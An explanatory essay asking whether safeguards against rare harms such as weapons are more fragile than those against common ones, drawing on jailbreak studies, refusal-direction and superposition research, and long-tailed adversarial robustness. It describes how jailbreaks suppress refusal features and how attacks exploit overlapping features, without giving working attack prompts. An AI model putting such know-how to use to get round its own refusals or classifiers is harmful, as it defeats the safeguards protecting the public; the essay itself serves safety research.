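# Are AI safeguards against rare harms more fragile than safeguards against common ones?

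## Three kinds of rarity, and what makes a safeguard fragile

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about nearly anything, including how to hurt people. Their developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, describes two common kinds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*: training the model to refuse malicious requests, and monitoring conversations to catch harmful output before the user reads it. Policies and benchmarks group these requests by type of harm, such as fraud, hate speech or biological weapons, and a model's safeguards can be much more reliable in some categories than in others.

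One proposed explanation is that some hazards, particularly niche weapons domains, appear so rarely in a model's training that the model represents them weakly, and its refusals about them break more easily as a result. That would be worrying, because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are among both the rarest and the most dangerous hazards. But "rare" can mean at least three things here, and "break easily" can mean at least two.

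### How developers train and guard a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. To predict well, the model has to learn about whatever the text covers, including chemistry and scams. Nothing in pretraining is meant to make the model decline requests.

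Safety training comes later and uses far less data. In one widespread method, direct preference optimization (DPO), each example holds a request, a safe response and an unsafe response, and training makes the safe response more probable relative to the unsafe one. The quality of such data varies a lot. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) cleaned and merged two popular public datasets for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* and kept only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. In one dataset, 82% of the responses labeled "chosen" were unsafe, and in the other, 87% of those labeled "rejected" were safe.

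OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has moved from flat refusals towards safe completions, an approach that trains the model on the content of its answers rather than on whether it refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that this made harmful answers less severe. A benchmark that scores every reply as either harmful or safe will miss some of this improvement.

Classifiers are programs separate from the finished model, often language models themselves, that read the user's input, the model's output or both, and block whatever looks harmful. In automated tests of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each reply in the context of the whole conversation. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic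 and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more computation. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system, and no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in the detail an undefended model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system refused 0.05% of production traffic, so it did not achieve this by blocking requests indiscriminately.

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The classic analysis, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and an attacker can set these goals against each other. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so the model has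 abilities that safety training didn't cover. This second reason is a close precursor of the rarity hypothesis, but Wei and colleagues mostly had unusual *forms* of input in mind, and whether the same thing happens with unusual *subjects* is a separate question.

### Rare in what?

Pretraining rarity is how seldom a concept appears in the text a model first learns from. Safety-training rarity is how small a share of the safety-training examples covers a harm category. Traffic rarity is how seldom users of a deployed system make requests in a harm category. These are easy to confuse, but a harm is often rare in one sense and not in another.

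Few ChatGPT users seem to ask about making biological weapons. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, relays a Wall Street Journal account of "hundreds" of users worldwide who asked how to make bioweapons or poisons, with most asking about poisons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* covers the same story and dates the requests from summer 2025 onward. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, so even a thousand such users would be about one in 700,000. Detection presumably missed some, but the topic would count as common only if detection had missed nearly all of them.

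Almost nobody asks an AI for help causing biological harm, but developers still put a lot of effort into dedicated defences because the worst case is so bad. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction), describes how OpenAI did this for its ChatGPT agent product. The company worked with biology and security experts to map how someone might misuse the system, and built a traffic-light scheme for biological content.

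Child sexual abuse looks like the reverse, at least in public data. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the harmful requests in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large log of real chatbot conversations, are heavily concentrated in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. Child sexual abuse made up only 0.9% of the training prompts that Kumar and colleagues used, yet their models gave no harmful answers in that category. This result rests on few cases, since the category made up 1.8% of the test prompts, but it does not fit the expectation that thin training coverage means weak refusal.

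Political campaigning had a similarly small share, 1.7%, and the same models gave harmful answers to 43.5% of requests in that category after standard DPO. Politics is almost certainly common in pretraining text, so this is a common subject with little safety coverage and a bad result. Copyright may be another. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) left copyright requests out of its tests because even fully safety-trained models handled them badly. It tentatively attributes this to a lack of decent copyright examples in the training data.

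A harm's published share of safety-training data depends on how finely the categories are divided. One safety-training set, in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), is 30.2% illicit or criminal behaviour, 23.1% harassment, hate and discrimination, and 3.6% self-harm. It has no weapons category, so any weapons requests fall under broader ones, and the published shares don't show how many there are. Pretraining rarity is a property of concepts, and a single harm category can include both common and rare ones. For example, a benchmark may file ordinary bombs and an obscure chemical agent under weapons, though bombs appear far more often in news reports and novels.

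### Fragile, or just bad to begin with?

The 43.5% for political campaigning is a baseline harmful response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers without a jailbreak. A safeguard is fragile if refusals drop steeply under attack, so measuring fragility also requires the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a given jailbreak.

Suppose a model answers 2% of malware requests when asked directly and 42% under attack, while for fraud it answers 40% directly and 45% under attack. The malware safeguard is more fragile, because the attack overturned 40 of every 98 malware refusals (41%) but only 5 of every 60 fraud refusals (8%). Someone who looked only at the attack results would conclude the opposite, because those results don't show that the fraud safeguard was already weak without an attack.

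Real results show the same split between models. After standard DPO, Yi-1.5-9B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to about 10% of direct requests, averaged over the three benchmarks Kumar and colleagues used, and to about 31% under five attacks. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 38% and 48%. Qwen gave harmful answers more often in both tests, but Yi's rate rose more under attack. The attacks used different prompts from the direct tests, so these increases are only rough estimates.

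Researchers can avoid this by removing the baseline failures before the attack starts. For their larger test set, Wei and colleagues kept only prompts that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused when asked directly, so every successful attack on those models overcame an existing refusal. Without a step like this, an attack success rate mixes baseline failures with refusals that the attack overcame. Deployed systems have baseline failures too. The UK AI Security Institute found that coverage can be uneven even within one category of misuse, with some malicious requests getting an answer without a jailbreak.

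### Features, directions and superposition

The rarity hypothesis is also a claim about what happens inside the model. As a model processes text, it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as being in French or concerning explosives. Single neurons are a poor guide to features because each one is usually involved in many unrelated computations. Researchers instead use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which break the activations into many features that can be interpreted separately. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a related tool, with 30 million features, to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a fair measure of how much this kind of tool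 can explain.

A network usually represents a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of change across many activations. The further the activations move along that pattern, the more strongly the feature is present. Refusal seems to work this way, at least to a first approximation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one such direction, which researchers call the refusal direction, in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it stopped the model from refusing.

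Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature cannot have a direction of its own, so the directions overlap. This causes interference: when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions receive a false signal. The tradeoff is usually worthwhile because most features are absent from most text, so overlapping features are seldom active together. How much room a rare feature gets in superposition is a mathematical question, and the rarity hypothesis depends on a particular answer.

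### A chain that can break in several places

The hypothesis is that when a model has seen few examples of a harm, it represents that harm weakly or with interference, so it recognizes the harm poorly, refuses weakly, and is easier to attack successfully. Each step could be false, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Few examples produce a weak representation. Theory can predict when this should happen, and experiments on small networks or on classifiers with lopsided training data can check it. In language models, researchers can count how often a concept appears in the pretraining text and see how clearly the model represents it. The step fails if a modest number of examples is enough, and in a corpus of that size even a "rare" concept might have plenty.
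2. A weak representation produces poor recognition of harm. This calls for measurements inside the model, to see whether the features or directions for harm respond less to rare hazards. They may not. A user who writes that they want to injure a crowd has given the game away, however obscure the substance they name.
3. Poor recognition produces a weak refusal. Here researchers can intervene, by strengthening or suppressing harm features and watching what happens to refusal.
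4. A weak refusal produces higher attack success. Public jailbreak benchmarks test this when they report results by harm category and include the direct requests for comparison. The step fails if the attack flattens strong and weak refusals alike.

Expert tests of deployed systems measure the combined effect of the whole chain, along with the classifiers and the company's priorities, so on their own they can show that safeguards for a category of harm are weak in practice but not why.

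Decent evidence supports the middle of the chain. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with two household products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. It refused, though it will write an advertisement for either product alone. Refusing requires both the chemical fact and the habit of declining. Across many prompts, the researchers found features for particular dangers, which are active mostly in pretraining-style text. These feed into general "harmful request" features, which are active mostly when a user asks an assistant for something. They suggest that pretraining supplies many separate concepts of harm, and that later training links these together and connects them to refusal.

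If that is right, rarity in pretraining data would weaken the model's concept of the particular danger, and rarity in safety training would weaken the connection between that concept and refusal. Rarity in traffic doesn't affect the network directly, but it gives the developer fewer real conversations to learn from and perhaps less reason to look. Whether safeguards against rare harms are more fragile also depends heavily on how general the "harmful request" features are. If a faint signal from an obscure hazard is enough to activate them, the safeguard against that hazard would benefit from the training on all the common ones, which would count against the hypothesis.

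A model can also detect harm in a request and still fail to refuse it. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) reports that two open chat models have separate sets of features for harm and refusal, that the harm features drive the refusal features, and that jailbreaks suppress the refusal features. *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers, most of all in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suspect that some successful jailbreaks exploit this gap by suppressing refusal whether or not the model has detected the harm. A clear representation of the hazard might not help much against such an attack.

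### What "inherently" would require

If attacks overturn more refusals in rare categories, the cause could be rarity itself or a lack of effort on those safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into developing, testing and deploying them. It also notes that some components, such as an additional monitoring model, may cover only one category of request and leave the others much more accessible. These differences could produce any pattern across categories, including one that looks like an effect of rarity.

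To call the weakness inherent, we would want to see it persist when severity, effort and training share are all equal. Severity matters because developers put the most resources into the harms they fear most, and because the line between acceptable and harmful is blurrier for mild harms. Effort includes classifiers, hours of testing and the quality of the examples, since a public dataset can contain many mislabelled pairs. Training share has to be equal so that the effect of rarity in pretraining can be separated from the effect of rarity in safety training. A clean experiment would take one hazard that is common in pretraining text and one that is rare, match them on all three factors, apply the same attacks with the same budget, and compare the share of refusals overturned.

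Even then, differences in how many benign uses each category has could skew the result. The institute says that categories with fewer benign uses may be easier to defend because the developer can block more without hurting legitimate users, and it links this to its finding that biological misuse is better defended than most. For example, refusing nearly all requests about an obscure weapon would affect almost no legitimate users, while doing the same for malware would shut out the people who fight it. Rare hazards may often have this advantage, which works against the hypothesis that their safeguards are more fragile.

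Even an inherent weakness might not be permanent. Suppose a safeguard against a rare hazard needs five times as many safety-training examples as one against a common hazard to become equally robust. With equal shares of the examples, it would be weaker, so its fragility would count as inherent. A developer who can easily produce the extra examples could still close the gap quickly.

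## Rare features in superposition theory

The rarity hypothesis assumes that a model represents rare hazards weakly. This might happen because the model saw too few examples to learn them, or because it has too little capacity to store them well. Superposition theory addresses the second explanation. Researchers study it in toy models, which are small networks whose features are known in advance and whose weights can all be inspected. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the toy model that most later work reuses.

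### How the toy model works

The input, *x*, is a list of *n* numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. Each feature is active with probability *p*. When it is active, its strength is a random number between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is 0. Elhage and colleagues call 1 − *p* the sparsity, so high sparsity means that features are seldom active.

The network compresses the list and then tries to restore it:

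1. It multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* to get *h* = *Wx*, a shorter list of *m* numbers. Every feature has its own column in *W*, and that column is the feature's direction.
2. It multiplies *h* by the same matrix turned on its side, *W*ᵀ. This gives each feature a readout, which measures how far *h* extends along that feature's direction.
3. It adds a bias *b*, an adjustable constant for each feature, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation with the name ReLU.

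The whole reconstruction is *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the following loss small, averaged over many inputs:

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The loss weights each feature's squared error by the feature's importance, *I*ᵢ. The experimenter chooses this value to represent how useful the feature would be for a real task.

For a single feature *i*, the readout before the ReLU is

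‖*w*ᵢ‖² *x*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all the other features. The part with *x*ᵢ is the true signal, and the sum is the interference. The overlap *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ is zero if the two directions are at right angles. If *w*ᵢ has length zero, the network has dropped the feature.

### Dropped, dedicated or shared

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes with a small network that has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features are always active, the trained network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four of them in two opposite pairs and drops the least important. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

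The ReLU lets two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. When only one of them is active, the other's readout is negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. Errors arise only when both are active and their signals partly cancel. A network without the ReLU cannot zero out the negative readout, so it never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose both features are active with probability *p*, and the first has importance 1 and the second importance *I*. The loss from sharing the dimension is (1 + *I*)*p*²/6, where *p*² is the probability that both are active together. The loss from dropping the second feature is *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4). If *p* is 10%, sharing gives the lower loss as long as the second feature is at least about 6% as important as the first. If *p* is 0.1%, the second feature needs only 0.05% of the first's importance. So when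 both features are much rarer, sharing is worthwhile even for a much less important second feature.

Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each combination of importance and sparsity for this two-feature case. They found the same three outcomes, in which a feature was dropped, shared a dimension with the other feature, or had a dimension to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes were abrupt.

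Elhage and colleagues mostly give all features the same sparsity and vary their importance. When they raise the sparsity, every feature becomes rarer at once, whereas the rarity hypothesis is about one rare feature among common ones. This difference is easy to miss in the summary of the toy-model work in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which describes dedicated dimensions for the most prevalent and important features and increasing superposition for "the long tail of rarer or less important features".

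### Rarity against importance

What does the network lose by dropping a feature? Its output for that feature becomes a constant, and the best constant is the feature's average strength, *p*/2. The error that remains is the variance, which is the average square, *p*/3, minus the square of the average, *p*²/4. The cost of dropping the feature is therefore

*I* × (*p*/3 − *p*²/4)

For a feature active 10% of the time, this is 0.0308 × *I*, and for one active 0.1% of the time, it is 0.000333 × *I*. The rarer feature therefore needs about 93 times the importance to be equally worth storing. Rarity and importance multiply, so rarity alone doesn't determine whether a feature is stored.

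Storing a feature also interferes with others, but a rare feature does so rarely. If the same two features, equally important, are stored in opposite directions in one dimension, they are active together on only 0.01% of inputs. Sharing the dimension therefore adds about 0.00003 to the loss, a tenth of the 0.0003 added by dropping the rare feature. The ratio would stay about the same for an even rarer feature, because both losses are proportional to its probability. A rare feature is therefore worth storing, however rare it is, if the direction opposite a more common feature is free.

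A rare feature fares worse when the model has no free place for it. Elhage and colleagues trained small models to represent five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature was active 5% of the time, the five formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more common moved the others away from it, and making it rarer moved them closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution dropped it and put the remaining four in two opposite pairs. Keeping the fifth feature had forced the four common ones to overlap with each other, and the loss from that overlap doesn't shrink as the fifth gets rarer. Training often got stuck in a worse arrangement, so a single run might not find the solution that drops the rare feature. The researchers therefore trained each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

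Two dimensions is an extremely tight fit, so the threshold of 2.5 is less alarming than it sounds for hazards that may be thousands of times rarer than everyday subjects. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same model in *Emergent phases of superposition*, using 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 are active at a time. Narrow networks drop some features even when all are equally frequent. Above a critical width, the network represents every feature.

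That critical width grows roughly as *E* log(*n*/*E*), where *E* is the average number of features active at once and *n* is the total number. Because of the logarithm, the width grows much more slowly than the total number of features. With 50 active at a time, going from 10,000 features to 10 million multiplies the critical width by only about 2.3. This is a serious argument against the idea that a large model lacks the capacity to represent obscure hazards.

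But the formula assumes that all features are equally frequent. When Guo and colleagues made a few features common and most of them rare, the critical width rose and the more frequent features took up more space. As the network got wider, it represented the more frequent features first, and it represented the rare ones only if it was wide enough.

Real language models seem to be wide enough to represent rare features, at least for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) built toy models in which features differ only in frequency, and found two regimes. Under weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features. Under strong superposition, it represents all of them with some overlap, and the frequent ones tend to have longer vectors. The researchers could move a network between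 the two regimes with weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights towards zero. They found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they examined. This evidence is less direct, and therefore weaker, for abstract concepts such as a class of weapon.

Niche weapons are worrying because they are rare and the stakes are high. Toy models can miss this combination even when they set frequency and importance separately. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), both decline in the same order, so the most common feature is also the most important.

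### Who suffers the interference

The interference in a feature's readout comes entirely from other features. It depends on how often and how strongly they are active and on how much their directions overlap with the feature's own, but not on how rare the feature itself is.

Guo and colleagues approximate the variance of this noise as the number of active features times their average squared strength times the average squared overlap. When a network stores far more features than it has dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/*m*. If a network stores 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and 50 are active, their formula gives a typical noise of about 0.24, where the average strength of an active feature is 1. With 4,000 dimensions, the noise falls to 0.1. In this approximation, rare and common features receive the same noise.

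But the same noise can do more damage to a rare feature. Suppose a common feature is active on 10% of inputs and a rare one on 0.1%, and their directions overlap by 0.3, about as much as neighbours in a regular pentagon. The common feature then puts a false signal into the rare one's readout on 10% of inputs, while true signals appear there on only 0.1%, so false signals outnumber true ones by a hundred to one. In the common feature's readout, the ratio is reversed.

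The network can correct for this with a negative bias, which acts as a threshold. A bias of −0.3 removes every false signal, since none is stronger than 0.3. It also removes every true activation weaker than 0.3, which is 30% of them because strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rest come out 0.3 too low. Elhage and colleagues observed that networks compensate by lengthening the vectors, which restores the strong activations. But if both vectors get longer, the false signals grow too, so the threshold has to rise and the weakest 30% of true activations are still removed.

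Whether the threshold is worth having depends on which feature it protects. These are the average losses for the two features, both with importance 1, ignoring the few inputs on which both are active:

| | Common feature, disturbed by the rare one | Rare feature, disturbed by the common one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it, no threshold | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
| Keep it, threshold of 0.3 | 0.0072 | 0.00007 |
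| Drop it | 0.031 | 0.0003 |

The common feature does best without a threshold, and the rare one does best with one. Without a threshold, the rare feature would be so noisy that dropping it would be better. If training can pick any value, loss is lowest with a threshold of about 0.27 for the rare feature and less than 0.002 for the common one. At these values, the rare feature loses about the faintest quarter of its activations, and the common feature loses almost none.

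Raising the rare feature's importance does not directly lower its threshold, because importance multiplies the feature's false alarms and misses equally. Greater importance can help only by making the overlap worth reducing.

Giving the two features opposite directions removes the need for a threshold but leaves a similar asymmetry. When the rare feature appears, the common one is also active 10% of the time and weakens or cancels it. The rare feature does the same to the common one in 0.1% of cases. Liu and colleagues found that less frequent features have shorter vectors, which would make the problem worse because shortening a vector shrinks the feature's own signal more than the interference it receives.

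A network can store a rare hazard and still miss it when its signs are faint. This is probably the best support the theory gives the rarity hypothesis.

### When overlap helps

So far the features have been independent of each other, but in real text they are not, which changes the effect of overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) fed the toy model Wikipedia text. Each feature was one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words, and each input listed the words that appeared in a block of 20 lines. The features therefore occurred, separately and together, about as often as words do in real text.

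The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly independent direction. When it was the only word in the input, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In ordinary text, the network captured over half of the variation in whether the word appeared, because related words added to its readout. This interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained the word. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, it helped in every sample, but the network can't reconstruct "mbar" when it appears in an unusual context.

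As the network got wider, the months of the year moved to nearly independent directions before the rarer Roman numerals did. Words that the network restored poorly still sat among related words, with medicine, astronomy and chemistry in separate groups, so the network could group a word correctly without being able to identify it. Elhage and colleagues had seen that in the extreme case, where two features always appear together and there is room for only one, the network stores their sum and loses the difference between them.

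This could help or hurt safeguards against rare hazards. An obscure weapon that usually appears in text alongside better-known weapons might share their directions. A model could then detect danger without knowing much about which weapon it is, and that may be enough for it to refuse. But an obscure hazardous chemical could just as easily share directions with harmless chemicals. And if recognizing a rare feature depends on the features that usually accompany it, a request that puts the hazard in an unfamiliar context could hide it. Many jailbreaks change a request's context, but Prieto and colleagues did not study harmful requests or attacks.

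### From interference to attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network makes a mistake. Elhage and colleagues noticed that superposition creates an obvious way to make one. An attacker can disturb a feature by slightly changing all the features that overlap with it, so that the interference adds up.

If all feature vectors have length 1 and the attacker can change the input by a total length of *d*, changing only the target feature moves its readout by *d*. Spreading the change across the overlapping features too moves the readout by *d* × √(1 + the sum of the squared overlaps). With a hundred neighbours that each overlap by 0.1, the readout moves 41% further. So many neighbours would almost never be active together in the right pattern in ordinary data, so training creates no pressure to prevent this.

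Elhage and colleagues tested how vulnerable models were to input changes of up to 10% of the average length of an input vector. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They worked out the best attack on each feature separately but used only the most damaging one, so the result describes whole models rather than individual features.

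Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They made the features sparser to produce more superposition, and the models became easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped, however, where the features formed opposite pairs, which suggests that the arrangement of features matters as well as the crowding. In the reverse experiment, adversarial training, in which half of the training loss came from attacked inputs, made models more robust and reduced their superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could not control superposition and could measure it only indirectly, by how well sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations. The reconstructions were better for the more robust versions, which fits the theory. All of the toy features had the same importance and frequency.

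*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tested classification, which is a little closer than reconstruction to deciding whether to refuse. A small network had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. With two dimensions, its accuracy on attacked inputs fell from 98.7% with one class per dimension to 11.1% with four. With five dimensions, the same change lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 33.5%, so the wider network did better when there were four classes per dimension. The successful attacks also closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps between features.

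In a further test, they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks that turned one of the overlapping classes into another did not affect the separate class's inputs. This shows that attackers exploit overlap, but it doesn't test how well the separate class resists attack.

Stevinson and colleagues' results on image classifiers are a reason not to expect too much from this mechanism. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they widened the layer just before the output from 0.2 dimensions per class to 1, and the average overlap between classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy on normal images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack barely moved, from 11.5% to 13.8%. The attack therefore overturned about 80% of correct answers in the most crowded network and about 85% in the least crowded one. Relieving the crowding in that layer did not make the classifier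 less fragile, although the pattern of overlaps did predict the shape of the attacks, especially in the crowded networks. The researchers conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) is the only study here that follows individual features. It uses 100 features in 20 dimensions, 30 strong and 70 weak, with a thirtyfold difference in strength. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. All the features were active equally often, so the results are about weak features, not rare ones. The study also doesn't measure how easily an attacker could disturb each of the remaining features.

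The result could still matter for rare features. Dropping a feature raises the loss in proportion to the square of the feature's strength, so dropping a weak feature raised it only 1/900 as much as dropping a strong one. Dropping a rare feature also raises the loss very little, so adversarial training might make a network more robust overall by discarding some of its rare features, but nobody seems to have tested this.

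None of these four studies compares the vulnerability of individual rare and common features, but the theory suggests that rare ones might be more vulnerable. In the pentagon experiment, the other features moved closer to the rarer one, and more overlap gives an attacker more leverage. A threshold also reduces the margin of safety. If a feature has strength 0.5 and no threshold, an attacker must push its readout down by 0.5 to silence it. With a threshold of 0.27, a push of 0.23 is enough. The threshold makes false alarms harder to cause, but someone trying to get past a safeguard wants to silence the feature. A toy model with unequal feature frequencies and a separate attack on each feature would test this with little compute.

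### What toy models leave out

Most of these networks only copy their input, and none of them involve requests or refusals. Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Some of the differences between these networks and real ones are directly relevant to rare hazards.

One difference between toy models and real training is the supply of examples. Liu and colleagues, for instance, draw new data at every training step and continue until the network stops improving, so even a rare feature eventually appears many times. A real hazard may appear in only a handful of documents. Toy models isolate the effect of limited room in the network, so they can't show how much damage a shortage of examples does.

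Importance also affects how well a model stores a feature. In a toy model the experimenter sets it, while in pretraining it amounts to how much the feature helps to predict text, however dangerous its subject is. A rare technical term could still have high importance, because once a document mentions it, knowing what it means may help to predict much of what follows. Safety training then changes which features are important, since missing a hazard now leads to a harmful answer. The arithmetic behind the factor of 93 is sound, but without a figure for importance it doesn't show whether a language model stores a feature for a particular weapon well.

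The attacks differ too. The toy attacks make tiny numerical changes to a known input. Someone writing a jailbreak can rewrite the whole request, but only using text, which may not be able to produce the exact combination of small changes that the toy attacks rely on.

Toy models also have nothing like the general "harmful request" features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those features might trigger a refusal even if the language model represents the particular hazard badly.

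## Rare classes in long-tailed learning

Image classifiers are well suited to studying the shortage of examples, which toy models leave out, because researchers can set the number of training images in each class, then attack the trained classifier and count its errors by class. In long-tailed data, a few head classes have most of the examples and many tail classes have few each. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

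Most of this work uses adversarial training, in which the classifier learns to label attacked images correctly.

### Two classes and one threshold

In *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) analysed a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a list of *n* numbers. In the head class, every number follows a normal distribution with mean η and standard deviation 1, and in the tail class the mean is −η. The head class has *r* times as many examples as the tail class, so *r* is the imbalance ratio. An attacker can shift every number by up to ε, which is smaller than η.

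The best linear classifier adds up the numbers, divides by √*n*, adds a constant *b*, and answers "head" if the result is positive. Adversarial training chooses the *b* that gives the fewest errors under attack. The share of attacked tail inputs that the classifier then gets wrong is

Φ(−√*n*(η − ε) + ln *r* / (2√*n*(η − ε)))

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term measures how far attacked tail inputs lie, on average, from the midpoint between the classes. The second term is *b*, how far the threshold has moved from that midpoint toward the tail class. Ordinary training sets *b* without accounting for the attack, so the second term becomes ln *r* / (2√*n*η).

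With *n* = 2, η = 1 and ε = 0.5, the values Cho and colleagues use for illustration, the error rates under attack are:

| Imbalance ratio | Tail error, ordinary training | Tail error, adversarial training | Head error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 32% | 41% | 12% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% | 3% |
| 50 | 75% | 98% | 0.03% |

Adversarial training makes the tail class less robust than ordinary training does, because guessing the more common class reduces total errors when the evidence is weak. The shift *b* equals ln *r* divided by the distance between the two classes' average scores. In this example, the attack halves that distance from 2.83 to 1.41, so the shift doubles. At a ratio of 50, the adversarially trained classifier misclassifies 91% of tail inputs even without an attack. By the standard it was trained on, it still does better than the ordinarily trained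 classifier, misclassifying 1.9% of all attacked inputs compared with 3.3%, because 98% of inputs belong to the head class.

In this model, rarity affects the error only through the ln *r* term. The formula assumes that the classifier knows both distributions perfectly, so a shortage of tail examples plays no part. If the developer counts each tail example *r* times in training, the term disappears and the tail error returns to 24% at any ratio, but the head error rises to 24% as well.

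Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Taming the Long Tail* that, for a similar model, the sign of *b* alone determines which class is less robust. They also showed that a developer can bring *b* to zero by training against stronger attacks on the rare class than on the common one. The extra strength needed grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the imbalance ratio. As they point out, an attacker can target rare classes, so a low error rate across all inputs provides little reassurance.

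### Too small a share, or too few examples?

*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes itself as the first study of adversarial robustness on long-tailed data. It compares adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 set, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, on a long-tailed version, and on a smaller balanced set with the same total size as the long-tailed one. Shrinking the set evenly lowered accuracy in every class. With the long-tailed set, accuracy fell from head to tail, so imbalance does damage beyond that of having less data overall. The head classes were more robust than with the full balanced set, as the two-class model predicts, since its head error falls as the ratio rises.

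Wu and colleagues' remedy, RoBal, combines several changes to the classifier and its training. Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, found that nearly all of RoBal's benefit came from one component, balanced softmax. During training, it adds a bonus to each class's score in proportion to the logarithm of the class's size, then leaves the bonus out afterwards. The bonus supplies the preference for common classes, so the network doesn't have to learn it. Balanced softmax alone matched RoBal's 29.5% accuracy under a strong attack and took little more than half as long to train.

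Cho and colleagues tested these methods on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 50. Their tail class was trucks, the rarest class, with 100 of about 14,000 training images. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range in a series of small steps. Under attack, plain adversarial training had an accuracy of 1.0% on trucks and 29.3% over all classes. The rebalanced methods reached between 22% and 37% on trucks. The best was Cho and colleagues' own method, which trains one classifier on evenly resampled data, then uses it to teach the final classifier.

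The accuracies without an attack make it possible to separate fragility from baseline failure:

| Method | Trucks, no attack | Trucks, under attack | Correct truck answers overturned | Correct answers overturned, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 12.7% | 1.0% | 92% | 44% |
| Balanced softmax | 63.2% | 22.0% | 65% | 48% |
| RoBal | 70.4% | 33.1% | 53% | 50% |
| Balanced teacher | 73.8% | 36.9% | 50% | 45% |

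Under plain adversarial training, most of the errors on truck pictures are present before any attack. The attack then overturns 92% of the few correct answers, about twice the share for all classes, so the rare class is also fragile. With a balanced teacher, the difference between trucks and all classes nearly disappears, although the number of truck pictures is the same.

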